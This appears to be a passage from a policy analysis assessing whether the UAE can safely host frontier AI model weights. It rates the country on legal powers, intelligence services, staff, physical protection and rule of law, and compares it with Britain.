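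G42 and Core42 are supposed to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for renewed approval. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define this phrase. Becoming a US company would give the US government a stronger claim over G42, but the UAE would keep its authority over the company's buildings and staff.

The rule doesn't mention model weights, so it neither permits nor forbids storing them in the UAE. In November the bureau abolished the separate export classification for weights, which was already unenforced. An American developer can therefore put closed weights in the UAE without a licence specific to weights, unless the Commerce Department intervenes by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

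The rule still affects the weights' safety. Approved recipients no longer need a licence for chips, so the bureau can no longer use licences to attach security conditions to each shipment. The rule also makes a stolen model easier to use, because the Emirati armed forces can now buy the chips to run it. However, it could help protect a site by letting the eight American companies import security equipment such as thermal cameras under the exception.

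### Emirati law

Emirati law protects companies fairly well against ordinary thieves. The 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who break into computer systems or take a business's confidential data. But public prosecutors decide which cases to bring, so the law does little to restrain the state.

The cybercrime law also gives prosecutors more reasons to investigate, because it criminalises spreading rumours and publishing material that damages the state's reputation, and a chatbot's users could easily do either. Prosecutors, not judges, authorise searches in criminal investigations, and the attorney general can approve the interception of communications. As in Britain, weights would seldom be evidence of a crime, but a company in the UAE could not count on an independent judge to consider this before a search. The powers of the state security service are much harder to establish from public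 sources.

The federal data protection law, also from 2021, exempts government data, public bodies that process personal data, and personal data held by the security and judicial authorities. It therefore places few limits on the officials a developer would worry about, and it does not cover weights, which are not personal data. Dubai's international financial centre has a stricter law, under which companies should check that an official request is valid and proportionate and seek written assurances where practicable. That law also covers only personal data, and federal criminal law still applies there.

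The state's record on encryption is more revealing than its statutes. In August 2010 the telecoms regulator announced it would suspend BlackBerry's email, messaging and web services because the phones sent encrypted data directly to servers abroad, beyond the reach of Emirati law. It dropped the plan shortly before the October deadline, saying the services now complied with its rules. Neither the regulator nor RIM, the phone's maker, explained what had changed. In 2009 the state-controlled carrier Etisalat had sent BlackBerry customers a supposed upgrade that RIM identified as surveillance software.

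In 2010 the regulator objected to encrypted material that passed through the country and that officials could not read. A developer that kept its keys in the United States would be asking the UAE to accept something similar. The government may well agree now because it wants the models, but it should do so in writing before the weights arrive. On present evidence, the UAE does not meet the criterion on legal powers.

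### G42, the security services and China

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which builds data centres. In most countries, an intelligence service that wanted access to a data centre would have to persuade or deceive the company that built it. Tahnoun's dual role removes that obstacle, although nothing public shows that he has used G42 to reach a customer's models.

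Project Raven showed that the Emirati state has the skills for covert access. It also has some motive, because the open models from its research institutes, such as Falcon, are well behind the leading American ones, and a stolen frontier model would be a large gain. But the UAE can also get a great deal of access to American models by agreement. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes agreements to use OpenAI's technology across the public sector. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects Stargate UAE to have enough capacity for every Emirati government agency and commercial institution.

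China is the third state of most concern. The New York Times reported in 2023 that American intelligence officials feared G42 could pass advanced technology to Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 denied wrongdoing. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. By early 2024, G42 had sold its Chinese investments. The national pledge to cut AI ties came a year later.

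These steps count in G42's favour, but outsiders cannot verify how complete they are. They also concern AI, while a data centre depends on other networks too. Emirati carriers built parts of their 5G networks with Huawei equipment, and American worries about this helped stall the sale of F-35 fighter jets. The UAE has already turned down a valuable American product over security terms, when it suspended the F-35 talks in December 2021, citing restrictions on its sovereignty among other reasons.

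Encryption would stop a carrier from reading the traffic of a site that holds weights, but the carrier could still interrupt the traffic or learn about the site's connections. Cisco is supplying the network security inside Stargate UAE, which is a good sign. The UAE does not meet the criterion on intelligence services, mainly because of its own services' record and because no independent body could expose them. The Chinese links add an uncertain amount of risk.

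### Staff, site and courts

Roughly nine in ten UAE residents are foreign nationals. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Microsoft's UAE team of almost 1,000 employees and related staff includes 40 nationalities. An employer has to check records from dozens of countries to vet such a workforce.

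Most foreign staff need a residence permit, often sponsored by their employer, which gives the state strong leverage over them, though some skilled workers have long-term visas. The state can also imprison foreigners, as it did Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student. Emirati officers arrested him in 2018, and a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying before the president pardoned him days later. Hedges said that his interrogators had pressed him to steal documents from the British Foreign Office. The UAE insisted that he was a spy and that it had treated him properly.

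The UAE's rating for staff should be "unknown". OpenAI and Oracle could bring in Americans for the few sensitive jobs at Stargate UAE and keep control of the encryption keys in the United States, but they haven't disclosed whether they will.

The UAE partly meets the criterion on physical protection. The American chip licences and Microsoft's agreement required protection against intruders. But Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the country in March, and the redesign of the campus is unfinished.

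The UAE also partly meets the rule-of-law criterion. Emirati courts rank well for commercial disputes but cannot restrain the rulers. London arbitration helps more than usual here because it could penalize G42, which the national security adviser controls. But the arbitration covers only Microsoft's contract, and the UAE had no investment treaty with the United States as of 2025.

| Criterion | Rating | What could raise it |
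|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Not met | A published undertaking that no official will demand weights or keys, with a judge to enforce it |
| Intelligence services | Not met | Ways to detect copying that G42 and the Emirati police do not control |
| Local staff | Unknown | Disclosure of who can reach the running machines and who can release keys |
| Physical protection | Partly met | Completed defences, and a plan for guarding damaged machines |
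| Rule of law | Partly met | A treaty that lets an American developer take the state itself to arbitration |

### What the UAE could hold

Public evidence does not fully confirm any of the five minimum conditions. Nobody outside the companies knows where the keys are, what local staff can reach, whether inspectors may arrive unannounced, or whether the government has agreed in writing that a developer may withdraw its weights. The ban on hostile suppliers looks the most likely to be met, because of Cisco's role at Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Microsoft presumably know the answers for their own sites and could publish most of them without making the weights easier to steal.

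A closed model no better than the best open model could run in the UAE with ordinary commercial security. Unreleased models, versions without safeguards and training runs should stay outside the country, because the UAE does not meet two of the criteria that protect secrecy and the limit for such work is strict.

The current public model is the hard case. If the developer satisfies all five conditions, the figures for the imaginary host with few sensitive local jobs give an added risk over five years of 2.8 percentage points when the chance of the government turning hostile is 10%. If that chance is 20%, the added risk is 5.9 points, which is over the limit of 5. The added risk reaches the limit when the chance is about 17%. These figures do not measure the UAE, but they show how two reasonable people might reach different decisions because they estimate that chance differently. Someone who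 thinks the Emirati government has a one-in-ten chance of trying to take the weights within five years would allow the current public model, while someone who thinks the chance is one in five would not.

### The case for trust

The US government's case rests on the alliance and on export controls. The Federal Register notice cites decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its help in the war with Iran, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It also describes an Emirati system for controlling sensitive trade, which an American export control officer in the country helps monitor. This is fair evidence that the UAE will stop chips from reaching China or Iran, but much weaker evidence that it would not take a model for itself.

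The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the arrangement set a new "Gold Standard" for protecting models as well as chips (Fortune, 2025). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The better argument for trusting the UAE is its self-interest, which is unusually strong because the country has staked much of its economic future after oil on American technology that it has to keep buying. G42 has a particular reason to behave well before its approval expires in April 2027. But self-interest does little to deter any host from a theft that nobody would notice.

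### The critics' case

Just Security argues that the administration gave up oversight and got little in return, with no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It expects that weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. This criticism is strongest for Emirati government agencies, whose approval has no end date, and weaker for G42, since the bureau can demand new terms when G42's approval expires. The rule also does not cancel the conditions of older licences, so they may still apply to chips that companies imported under those licences.

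Just Security also warned that Chinese companies could use Emirati data centres remotely now that licences no longer prevented it. The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access addresses much of that problem. The greater danger to weights is Chinese access to the site's staff, suppliers or networks, because renting computing power in Abu Dhabi does not give a Chinese customer a copy of an American model stored there.

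Conflicts of interest are the hardest criticism to answer. Before the November 2025 chip approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. This timing does not prove that the purchase led to the approvals. Microsoft owns part of G42, and Microsoft's president sits on G42's board. In 2024, OpenAI took money from MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, and Lee reports that funds in the region are discussing a further financing round of $20–30 billion.

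Each of the parties best placed to notice a breach therefore has a financial incentive to keep quiet about it. This is a good reason for somebody with no stake in the deal to inspect the sites, and for an assessor to give little weight to assurances from the companies alone, though it isn't evidence of a breach.

### The same test applied to Britain

If the criteria always favoured America's closest allies, they would be no more useful than a list of allies. Britain is a useful comparison with the UAE because OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced a Stargate project there in September 2025.

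Britain partly meets the criterion on legal powers. A judicial commissioner must approve its surveillance notices, but the operator may have to keep them secret from the owner of the weights. Britain also partly meets the criterion on intelligence services. Its services are highly capable and reportedly hacked an ally's telecoms company, but they answer to overseers with real powers. The criterion on staff is again rated "unknown" until a developer discloses who can do what at a particular site. Britain meets the criterion on physical protection as far as a country can, because it is much less exposed to missiles and drones than the Gulf. It also meets the criterion on the rule of law, though Parliament can override the courts.

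Britain does better than the UAE on four criteria, as one would also expect from a list of allies. In other cases, the criteria and such a list give different results. The July rule put the UAE in the same favoured group as Britain, but the UAE's ratings stay the same because the rule didn't change Emirati courts, surveillance powers or the control of G42. Britain could still fail the minimum condition on withdrawing weights, despite its closeness to Washington. Neutral Switzerland, which the Biden administration left off its list of 18 low-risk countries, would do well on courts.

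Alliances are more likely to bias the rating for intelligence services than any other rating. An American assessor may excuse Britain's spying because it seldom targets American companies. A French developer would have less reason to do so, and might rate Britain lower while rating the UAE about the same. An assessor can check for this bias by repeating the exercise from the point of view of a developer in a third country. If only the intelligence rating changes, the other ratings do not depend on the developer's country.

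Companies' choices of location are weak evidence of whether the UAE can hold weights safely. In June 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-5.4 for customers who reserved capacity in its British, Japanese or Australian regions, but nothing newer than GPT-5.1 in the UAE. It didn't offer GPT-5.4 on those terms in Sweden or South Korea either, so the model's absence from the UAE isn't a clear sign of caution. OpenAI, by contrast, guarantees ChatGPT customers local inference in the UAE but not in Britain, Japan or Australia. Capacity and customer demand probably explain more of this pattern than any judgement about where weights are safe.
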